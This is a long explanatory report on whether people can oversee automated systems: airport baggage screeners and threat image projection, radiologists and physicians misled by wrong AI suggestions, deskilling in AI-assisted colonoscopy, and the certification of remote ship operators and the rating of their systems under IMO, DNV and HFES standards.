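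The evidence that inserting known targets improves detection is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found a benefit from scattering known targets through the task, which is closer to how TIP works. In simulated breast screening, however, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

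Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the machine. TIP largely avoids this problem because it simulates a weapon in a bag, not a fault in the X-ray equipment. Screeners who find these fictional weapons learn to be suspicious of bags, as intended.

### Do fictional threats predict real ones?

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of TIP images and considered about a third unrealistic. Projecting a fictional item at a random position can produce a bag that nobody could pack or leave visible traces of editing, so a screener might score well by spotting these flaws.

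The best check is a covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 such tests at one European airport between 2015 and 2019 with the same screeners' threat image projection (TIP) records. The items were all hidden in bags, and screeners found 79% of them.

Screeners who did better on threat image projection (TIP) also did better in covert tests. Those with a TIP detection rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, for example about an 85% chance of finding the item instead of 79%. The larger study improves on an earlier one by Stephen Mitroff's team, which found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, but it covers only one airport.

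The item's difficulty mattered more than the screener's record. In the tests rated hardest, the odds of success were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A screener with a 90% chance of finding an easy item would have had about a 52% chance of finding a hard one. The true gap may be smaller, because the airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the outcome, and an item that somebody has just missed tends to look difficult. Even so, an airport can clearly raise or lower its detection rate in covert tests by choosing easier or harder items.

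TIP scores were higher than covert test scores, so a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones. TIP is better evidence of who needs help, but Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 projected items per screener to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones tolerably well, and more where the result could lead to compulsory retraining. The number needed grew over the four years because average detection rose to around 90%, which left only small differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its image library each year, so most images could stay in use for years.

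The feedback can also mislead screeners in a less obvious way. If a screener presses the button for a real bomb, she sees a message that there is no fictional item. This should worry her more, but if every threat she has found was fictional, she may take the message to mean that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP, so that screeners sometimes find a real object in the bag.

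American covert tests reported in 2015 found a miss rate of 95%, compared with 21% at the European airport. The American figure is a poor measure of image reading, although *Individual differences* cites it as evidence of how often baggage screeners miss rare targets. A covert test can examine the whole checkpoint, including hand searches and pat-downs, and a weapon taped to a tester's leg never appears in an X-ray of his bag. Testers who know a checkpoint's weaknesses can also choose items that are especially hard to find. The two miss rates therefore can't be used to compare the two groups of screeners. The American result is still alarming as a measure of the checkpoint. The US also uses TIP and sends screeners with poor monthly results for retraining, but monitoring individuals this way did not prevent a failure on that scale.

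### When software raises the alarm

Explosive detection systems analyse bags and raise alarms automatically. European rules require an alarm when the system detects explosive material, when an object prevents it from detecting explosives, and when the contents are too dense to analyse. The operator therefore needs to know whether an alarm means that the bag may contain a bomb or that the system could not check it. The absence of an alarm shows only that the software found no explosive and nothing that blocked its analysis, so it gives no indication of whether the bag contains a knife.

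Because bombs are so rare, almost every alarm is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags 95% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags, and that one bag in ten million contains a bomb. For every bomb it flagged, it would also flag more than 500,000 harmless bags. A screener who has resolved thousands of alarms without finding anything has good reason to expect the next to be false, and may look less carefully. She may also relax when no alarm sounds, because the software has already examined the bag.

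On a machine with automated explosives detection, threat image projection (TIP) must show each fictional bomb either with an alarm or without one. Bombs with alarms test whether the screener takes alarms seriously, while the others test whether she can catch a bomb that the software missed. A system that only showed bombs with alarms would train her to wait for the alarm, which is automation bias. Airports need both kinds, along with false alarms on harmless bags to test whether she clears those correctly. The validation by Buser and colleagues does not show how well screeners would do, because its machines had no automated explosives detection and the researchers excluded data from newer systems on trial.

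*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) requires explosive detection systems installed before September 2022 to meet at least "standard 3", and postpones the stricter standard 3.2 for new installations by a year, to September 2027. Some approved machines can screen cabin bags with laptops and liquids still inside, which saves passengers time but leaves more objects in the image. A member state may try a screening method outside the regulation for up to 18 months, or 30 with an extension. It must first show the European Commission how it will maintain the overall level of security, and then report progress at least every six months.

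These rules require separate tests for the equipment and the screener. A laboratory tests the detection equipment, and the EU's database of approved equipment records the version of each machine's detection algorithm. Screeners take an image test and then recertify at least every three years, regardless of when the algorithm changes. The public certification rules do not specifically require a test of how well screeners work with the software, for instance when it raises a false alarm or misses a threat.

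The same regulation does require the authority to approve a dog and its handler as a team. Under the 2026 amendment, the handler must first pass a theory exam and the dog an odour recognition test. Approval lasts no more than 12 months. The approval procedure has to simulate each area where they will work, and it measures whether the handler can interpret the dog's reaction and respond correctly. A screener faces much the same task when the software flags a bag.

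## Physicians who check diagnostic AI: does training prepare them?

Many physicians now see an AI system's assessment before they have settled on their own. In mammography, software may rate how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. In colonoscopy, it draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video. Chatbots propose diagnoses from a written case history. The physician is in the loop because she usually decides what happens next. Her years of training and her licence are evidence that she can practise medicine, but they don't show how often she notices that the software is wrong.

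### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks, which guides further care. The researchers had chosen the system's suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The experience figures below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

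| Group (average experience with mammograms) | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (5 months) | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (13 months) | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (almost 11 years) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, any wrong answer meant the radiologist had rejected it, so the false-alarm rate was about 20% in the inexperienced group and 18% in the very experienced one. When the suggestion was wrong, any correct answer meant the radiologist had caught the error. The detection rate was therefore at least 20% in the inexperienced group and 46% in the very experienced one, and possibly higher, since a radiologist could reject the wrong category but choose another wrong one. Still, the least experienced radiologists may have rejected correct suggestions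 about as often as wrong ones.

Experience probably helped because a radiologist who trusts her own reading can weigh it against the system's suggestion. The inexperienced group rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. But grading a mammogram takes judgment even for experts, and the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category almost one time in five when the system suggested the right one. If an image could plausibly fall into either of two categories, a suggestion can sway a radiologist without her feeling that she has given up her own opinion.

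The fall in accuracy may overstate the harm. Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have graded correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on physicians and AI, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. However, the AI's high error rate in the study did not necessarily exaggerate the harm, because frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, and the evidence from baggage screening suggests that rarer ones would be easier to miss.

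In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

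Experience seems to have protected these readers fully, although each figure rests on only 30 readings. The task may explain part of the difference from mammography. A reader can check a marked artery by looking at that spot, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a whole examination.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

A radiologist can also be misled when AI fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its examinations contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the readers found many of these cancers without AI, so difficult images are a less likely explanation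 for the fall.

AI support can still improve screening overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study if AI helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss.

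A screening programme could reasonably adopt AI based on the MASAI trial. But it would still not know which of its radiologists catch the cancers the AI misses, and a woman whose cancer the AI misses could be worse off than if it had not been used.

Individual physicians cannot detect some failures of diagnostic AI on their own. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so the hospital has to count the patients for whom no alert sounded.

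### Twenty hours of AI training

The research on images leaves open whether teaching physicians about AI would help them resist its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that came closer to answering this question. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

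Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers gave half the physicians the model's original recommendations, and gave the other half a version with errors planted in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

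Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. Under the registration, an answer earns one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and further points for findings that support or oppose each diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The most likely diagnosis counts the most, with 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative.

| Average score | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
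|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice (84.9 minus twice the unadjusted gap of 11.6). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among physicians who read a planted error.

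Neither score measures how often physicians detected ChatGPT's errors, because a physician might distrust a wrong answer and still lose points for not finding the right one. The scores also don't show how often physicians rejected sound advice, so readers cannot tell a group that became suspicious of everything from one that was selectively careful.

The trial was also small, took place in one country and used written cases, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. Half the cases contained errors, which is far from normal practice. For anyone deciding whether to buy such a course, the most important limit is that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trained physicians lost 14 points. Untrained physicians might have lost 28, which would mean the course halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it did nothing. As Sánchez notes, the trial shows only that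 training did not prevent the effect in this group.

To separate these possibilities, a study would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, giving some in each group sound advice and the rest flawed advice. Until someone runs that comparison, completing such a course is weak evidence that a physician has the competence that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires.

### Better users, not necessarily better checkers

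AI training may help physicians a lot in other ways. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial in Pakistan, in which 58 trained physicians completed similar cases with or without a language model. Those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. By contrast, Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it.

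The Pakistani trial again trained both groups, so its results can't establish whether the training explains the difference. Its physicians may also have had more to gain, because they scored much lower without the model than those in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different cases.

In both trials, the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. The gap was 11.5 percentage points in Pakistan, and GPT-4 alone reached a median of 92% in the earlier trial. A physician could have raised her average score by copying every answer from the model, so courses that measure success by average scores may reward accepting the model's answers unchecked, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

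Sánchez suggests why diagnosis is so hard to oversee. A physician can quickly check a box around a possible polyp by looking at that spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. This explanation fits the results, but none of these trials tested it.

A course about AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If physicians defer to confident advice whatever its source, learning how language models work won't be enough. They would need to practice checking advice against the evidence, including in cases where the advice is wrong and they find out immediately afterwards. X-ray screeners get that kind of practice from image training, with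 better results.

### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

A physician who relies on AI every day might become worse at finding abnormalities herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps. They used the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. (It is not the share of adenomas found, since nobody knows how many she missed.)

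The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

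The design can't establish that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed at about the same time could have contributed. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, says the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it roughly compares autumn with winter. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers' statistical adjustment missed. If the clinics also became busier, endoscopists might have hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. A stronger study would have introduced AI at some centres and not at others, and compared how the two groups changed.

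Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

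| Examinations that found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the gain that this group appeared to keep afterwards.

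The two studies tested different situations, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that abandons its system, but it would be less reassuring for one whose system fails suddenly, when its endoscopists were using it the day before.

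The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a harmful effect of AI.

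Other studies are more reassuring but have similar weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though the endoscopists could have improved for other reasons during that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of six endoscopists, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI, but six people are too few to settle the matter. Loss of skill is a plausible risk supported by one worrying result, and hospitals could monitor it cheaply by having endoscopists do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find.

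Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for AI use, since they benefited most. In the mammography experiment, however, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A department that gives AI to its trainees therefore still needs someone else to catch the AI's errors.

### Warnings and first opinions

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second trial, tested whether warnings could help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also shown how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of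 judgments by three language models from different families.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary gives no detection rate, so the gain could have come from catching more errors, accepting more sound advice, or both. The researchers tested the two parts of the warning only together, so the general figure may have contributed nothing.

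The light reminds a physician to be careful and also shows her which answers to doubt. In effect, other AI systems do part of the checking for her, which is useful as long as they recognise the error. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, she sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to question it. A proper test of physicians who use such a display would include some wrong answers with green lights.

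Another approach is to have the physician record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. Sánchez treats this order as part of sound reliance on AI, although as a concept rather than a tested remedy. The record also helps measure readiness, because it separates two failures that produce the same final score. A radiologist may grade a mammogram correctly and then change her answer to match a wrong suggestion, or she may be wrong from the start and need help with reading mammograms.

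Committing first also has drawbacks. It takes time, and much of the appeal of AI in screening is that it reduces the work of reading. It may also make physicians stubborn. Goh and colleagues suspected that some physicians in their trial dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted a first impression. A trial of committing first should therefore count both the good advice physicians reject and the bad advice they catch.

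### What a reader test can show

Pedersen and colleagues cite a curriculum published by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy for using AI safely and effectively. Completing such a curriculum would be the same kind of evidence as the 20 hours of training in Pakistan, unless it ended with a test on real AI errors.

In breast screening, a reader test set would suit such a test. It is a collection of past mammograms with known outcomes. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) built a research test set from examinations at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm between 2010 and 2013. Two years of follow-up established which women had cancer. Radiologists assessed the mammograms without AI, waited at least six weeks so that they would remember less, and then assessed them again with a commercial AI system.

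A radiologist who does well in the first round has shown that she can read mammograms. If she does better in the second, the AI probably helped her, although practice could also have helped because the AI round always came last. Neither result shows that she can catch the AI's errors unless the examiners separately score the cases it got wrong. They would need both cancers that the AI failed to mark and healthy breasts that it flagged, just as airports need fictional bombs with and without an alarm.

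The examiners would also need a rule for what counts as an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (physicians in specialist training), counted automation bias only when the resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. It grouped BI-RADS categories by their consequences for the patient, so a resident who chose category 1 instead of 2 was not penalized, because both are benign. Under a stricter rule, a resident could fail for a disagreement that would not have changed the patient's care.

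The prevalence effect is a concern even with a well-scored test set. Half of the women in the Karolinska set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in MASAI. The number of AI errors in the test also matters. With 12 errors, as in the mammography experiment, each one changes a radiologist's detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A radiologist who catches nine may be no better than one who catches seven, so a hospital's pass mark of eight would separate them largely by luck.

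## Remote ship operators: certifying the person and rating the system

An autonomous cargo ship can sail with few or no people aboard while an operator supervises it from a remote operations centre ashore, using cameras, radar and other sensors. Two kinds of readiness framework apply to this work. One certifies the operator, much as European airports certify X-ray screeners. The other assesses whether the control centre's equipment and software are fit for people to use.

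### The job ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, which appears in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, navigation software should not be able to use a voyage plan until the ship's master has checked and approved it, so the master is in the loop. Once the ship is under way, the software may steer around other vessels by itself while an operator watches, which puts the operator on the loop.

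Operators usually have more time to intervene on a ship than in a car. Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 12 knots each. When they are two nautical miles apart, the software on one alerts its remote operator that it cannot identify the other. The ships would meet in five minutes. If the operator's ship must begin its turn at least two minutes before that, she has three minutes to notice the alert, understand the situation and act. This may be enough if she was already watching that ship. If she must first spend two minutes on an engine fault aboard another ship, she has one minute left to understand traffic she has not been following.

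Adding ships therefore makes the job harder even if each ship is as reliable as before. The IMO's code gives the example of a centre whose operators have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second, the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. A centre that operates several ships also needs a staffing document for each and a plan for covering all of them.

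The operator should not be the only safeguard. Uber's test car in Tempe held back its emergency braking while it waited for the operator. The code instead calls for a ship to enter a "fallback state" when it can no longer stay within the conditions in which it can operate safely. Its designers define this state in advance, such as slowing down or holding position. But a ship that stops in a busy channel can endanger others, so it may need several fallback states, and the operator must know which one to expect.

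### What is lost away from the bridge

*Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) describes how moving ship operators ashore can weaken their situation awareness. On board, they are used to vibrations, sounds and smells, and can feel the ship move and see the water around them. In a control centre, they depend on digital systems for all of this.

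An officer on the bridge may notice a change in the engine's vibration without looking for it, but an operator ashore can notice it only if someone has set up the system to measure, transmit and display vibration. Designers can replace only the cues they know about, and experienced officers may not be able to list all the cues they use.

The connection to the ship can also cause errors. If the video freezes on an empty sea, it looks the same as live video of an empty sea. The IMO's code therefore calls for operators to know the state of the connection, which systems they can control and which location currently has control. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time.

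Working ashore can also make it easier to get help. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague at another station, whereas an officer alone on a bridge at night has to wake somebody up. The help available ashore still depends on staffing, since a colleague already handling three ships may be unable to take a fourth.

### What the IMO's code asks of operators

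The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). In the meantime, countries can gain experience by trying out the voluntary code. The code applies to cargo ships, not passenger ferries.

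The code's clause on human oversight resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. The code also expects the people responsible for an autonomous ship to "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions. This is demanding because, as Bainbridge's work explains, an operator who rarely steers a ship loses practice at steering it.

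The code partly addresses the problem by calling for watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive, and for "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness before taking control. It gives no figure for "ample", but a company could work one out for each kind of emergency, as in the example of the approaching ships, and then test whether its operators can meet it.

For remote operators, the code recommends qualifications at least equal to those in the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on the training and certification of seafarers. It adds five further elements:

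- The operator demonstrates that she can perform the functions at her level of responsibility.
- She receives training in remote operation, and somebody evaluates her knowledge, proficiency and experience.
- She learns how the centre's and the ship's systems work.
- She becomes familiar with the particular ship assigned to her, including its equipment and emergency procedures.
- She takes part in drills for that ship where appropriate.

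This is more specific than the AI Act's requirement of "necessary competence", because it calls for a demonstration and an evaluation. But it leaves others to set the test and the pass mark, as AVSC's practice for safety drivers does.

Under the rules, one human master should be responsible for the ship at any given time, however autonomous it is. The master may work ashore only if nobody is aboard. An incoming master needs time to understand the situation before taking command, as does an incoming remote operator before taking over a watch.

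One provision could make the loss of skill worse by letting a flag state count experience in a remote centre as equivalent to service at sea when seafarers renew their certificates. This makes sense for somebody whose job is now ashore, but it could allow an operator to keep her certificate for many years without standing on a bridge. Johnsen and Aminoff warn that future remote crews may have no experience offshore. The provision does not allow that, since it applies to renewing a certificate rather than getting a first one.

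### DNV's certificate for the person

DNV is a Norwegian classification society, a private organisation that checks ships against technical standards. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, its competence standard for remote control centre operators, DNV-ST-0324, was the industry's first. A companion document, DNV-RP-0323, recommends how to train, examine and certify operators against the standard.

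DNV's standard *Competence of remote control centre operators* (August 2021) applies to large control rooms and to small set-ups where someone ashore supports a crew on board. A new edition, published in October 2022, suggests a minimum level of knowledge and skill in navigation, machinery, communication and cargo. DNV also lists emergency handling, managing people and resources in the centre, and interaction between people and machines. The examples in this table are invented to show what each area could involve.

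| Competence area | What an operator might have to do |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Take over when the software cannot resolve an encounter with another ship |
| Machinery | Tell a faulty engine from a faulty sensor |
| Communication | Answer a port or a nearby vessel on behalf of a ship with nobody aboard |
| Cargo | Recognise from sensor readings that a refrigerated container is warming up |
| Emergencies and resources | Reassign ships among colleagues when a fire breaks out on one of them |
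| Interaction with machines | Know what the software is doing and when to override it |

An area such as "navigation" is too broad to be a competence in the sense used here, because nobody can test it directly. An examiner has to turn it into a task, like those in the right-hand column, and then add a time limit and a pass criterion.

DNV's recommended practice *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) covers competence development, time spent working in a centre, assessment, certification and recertification. It also covers how to credit skills that a candidate already has. DNV uses separate notations for specific operational areas, so a certificate can show what kind of work its holder has qualified for.

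Relevant experience in another industry can replace the time in a centre, if the candidate documents it and somebody evaluates it case by case. An air traffic controller, for instance, knows how to follow several moving objects on a screen and hand one over to a colleague, but may have no feel for how long a loaded ship takes to turn. The rule widens the pool of recruits for a job that hardly anybody has done before, but it makes the final assessment more important because candidates will arrive with very different gaps in their knowledge and skills.

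DNV can also certify the organisations that run the examinations, under a separate standard described in its *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons*. They must grade examinations against clearly defined criteria, and the organisations' own certificates last five years. Anyone can check an operator's certificate in an online database if the issuer has registered it there.

DNV developed the two documents with the ship technology company Kongsberg Maritime, the shipping group Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. The companies knew more about the new job than almost anybody else, but they also had an interest in requirements they could meet, and DNV has an interest in a scheme that creates demand for certificates. The competences may still be right, but a flag state that relies on the scheme would do well to compare operators'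 certification results with how they later perform at work.

DNV describes its list as a foundation that operators' training must supplement with suppliers' manuals and details of the particular system. It also expects to amend the list frequently as the technology changes. A certificate can therefore show that an operator has the general competences for the job, but to show that she is fully ready, the company must also test her on the system she will supervise.

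### Nine levels for the system

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (ANSI/HFES 400-2021) takes the opposite approach, rating a technology from 1 to 9 on how ready it is for safe and effective human use. Despite the scale's name, the standard expressly excludes the physical or mental readiness of the people who operate the technology.

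The scale copies the structure of Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA created to track whether equipment for space missions was mature enough to use. A committee of eleven, led by Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and engineering laboratory, wrote the standard. Its other members included specialists from the Federal Aviation Administration, General Motors and the defence company Northrop Grumman.

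The nine levels fall into three phases. Developers study people's needs in levels 1 to 3, test increasingly realistic prototypes in levels 4 to 6, and test and use the finished system in levels 7 to 9. The right-hand column illustrates each level with a hypothetical display that shows alarms from three ships.

| Level | What the developers do | The alarm display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather basic knowledge of relevant human abilities and limits | Review how people respond to several alarms at once |
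| 2 | Define concepts and guidelines for human use | Adopt a rule of one alert per situation |
| 3 | Set requirements that support human performance | Require that operators can identify the right ship within ten seconds |
| 4 | Compare designs using models, mock-ups and tests of single tasks | Compare one list for all ships with a separate column for each |
| 5 | Test prototypes on realistic parts of the job, with users from outside the design team | Ask operators to respond to simulated engine failures |
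| 6 | Measure performance with a working prototype in a highly realistic setting | Ask operators to stand a full watch in a simulator |
| 7 | Test the final development version in its operational environment, across all tasks | Install the display in the centre and include lost connections |
| 8 | Validate the production version before full release | Repeat the tests with the exact version that the centre will use |
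| 9 | Monitor performance in service | Record missed alarms and response times, and analyse errors |

Johnsen and Aminoff explain that each level comes with questions about safety, usability and the fit between people and the rest of the system. Human factors specialists work through these questions with experts in the work itself. To complete a level, the project must meet the level's exit criteria, and the specialists must justify their judgment.

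For the alarm display, a question at level 5 might be whether operators can tell which ship an alarm concerns. The exit criterion might require at least 11 of 12 operators to choose the right ship within ten seconds, and the evidence would be a test report. Suppose all 12 succeed when one ship raises an alarm, but five acknowledge the wrong alarm when two ships raise them within seconds of each other. The display fails the criterion, so the developers group the alarms by ship, as the IMO's code recommends, and repeat the test. This time 11 succeed, and the display can move to the next level.

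The test at level 6 could reveal a different fault. During a full simulated watch, for example, a harmless alarm about a cargo sensor might sound every few minutes. By the third hour, several operators silence it without reading it, and two also silence a new steering alarm that has the same sound. The ten-minute exercise at level 5 could not have shown this because it is too short for the habit to form. The developers could give steering alarms a distinct sound, but they would do better to fix the cargo alarm as well, since its repetition made the operators complacent.

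At level 7, the display is tested in the real control centre, where an alarm at the next desk may sound like the operator's own. The IMO's code calls for remote operators to take part in validating systems in real scenarios before certification. That makes sense because they know the work, but operators who helped develop a display also know it better than a new recruit will. The final tests should therefore include some people who are seeing it for the first time after ordinary training.

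### Keeping pace with the technology

Developers following the standard compare the human rating with the technology rating. If the technology is at level 5 and the human work is at level 4, the project's risk is medium. A gap of two levels makes the risk high. Once the technology reaches level 7, even a one-level gap makes the risk high, because changes are harder to make by then.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society cites older research in which changing a system after its design was final cost up to 60 to 100 times more. Rearranging icons on a modern display is unlikely to be that expensive. But if the display turns out to need data that the ship's sensors don't collect, every ship will need new ones, and the older estimate becomes more plausible.

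It also estimates that human error accounts for 60% to 90% of accidents and incidents across a wide range of systems. Johnsen and Aminoff report that, in research on the oil and gas industry, poor design that undermines situation awareness is a root cause of 50% to 80% of accidents. The two ranges may partly describe the same kinds of event. If a display mixes up the ships and an operator acknowledges the wrong ship's alarm, the event involves both human error and poor design. An investigator who stops at "human error" will probably recommend retraining, and Elish's moral crumple zone begins with this sort of choice.

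### The rating of an autonomous ferry

Johnsen and Aminoff applied the scale to a project to build an autonomous passenger ferry and its control room. The technology was at level 4 or 5, but on the human side the project had only partly met levels 1 and 2. Even if it had completed level 2, its risk would have been high or very high on the standard's matrix.

The developers had done extensive work on human-centred design, but had not documented it systematically or organised it according to the scale. The assessment team filled the gaps. For level 1, it described how the operator's role would change and where remote supervision could go wrong. For level 2, it added guidelines on alarms and on the information operators need, listed possible errors and misuse, and defined measures of successful performance.

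The low rating therefore reflected both work that nobody had done and work that nobody had written down. A project with tidy records could outscore one with a better display. The records are still useful, because if the person who chose the alarm layout leaves, her successor needs to know which errors it was meant to prevent.

Johnsen and Aminoff found that the scale gave useful structure to a project with limited expertise in human factors and raised the team's competence. It also helped the developers find gaps while they could still close them. This is encouraging evidence that the scale is usable, but it comes from one project, which the researchers assessed in retrospect and did not compare with a similar project that did not use the scale. The project had also not yet reached the later levels, where operators' performance matters most.

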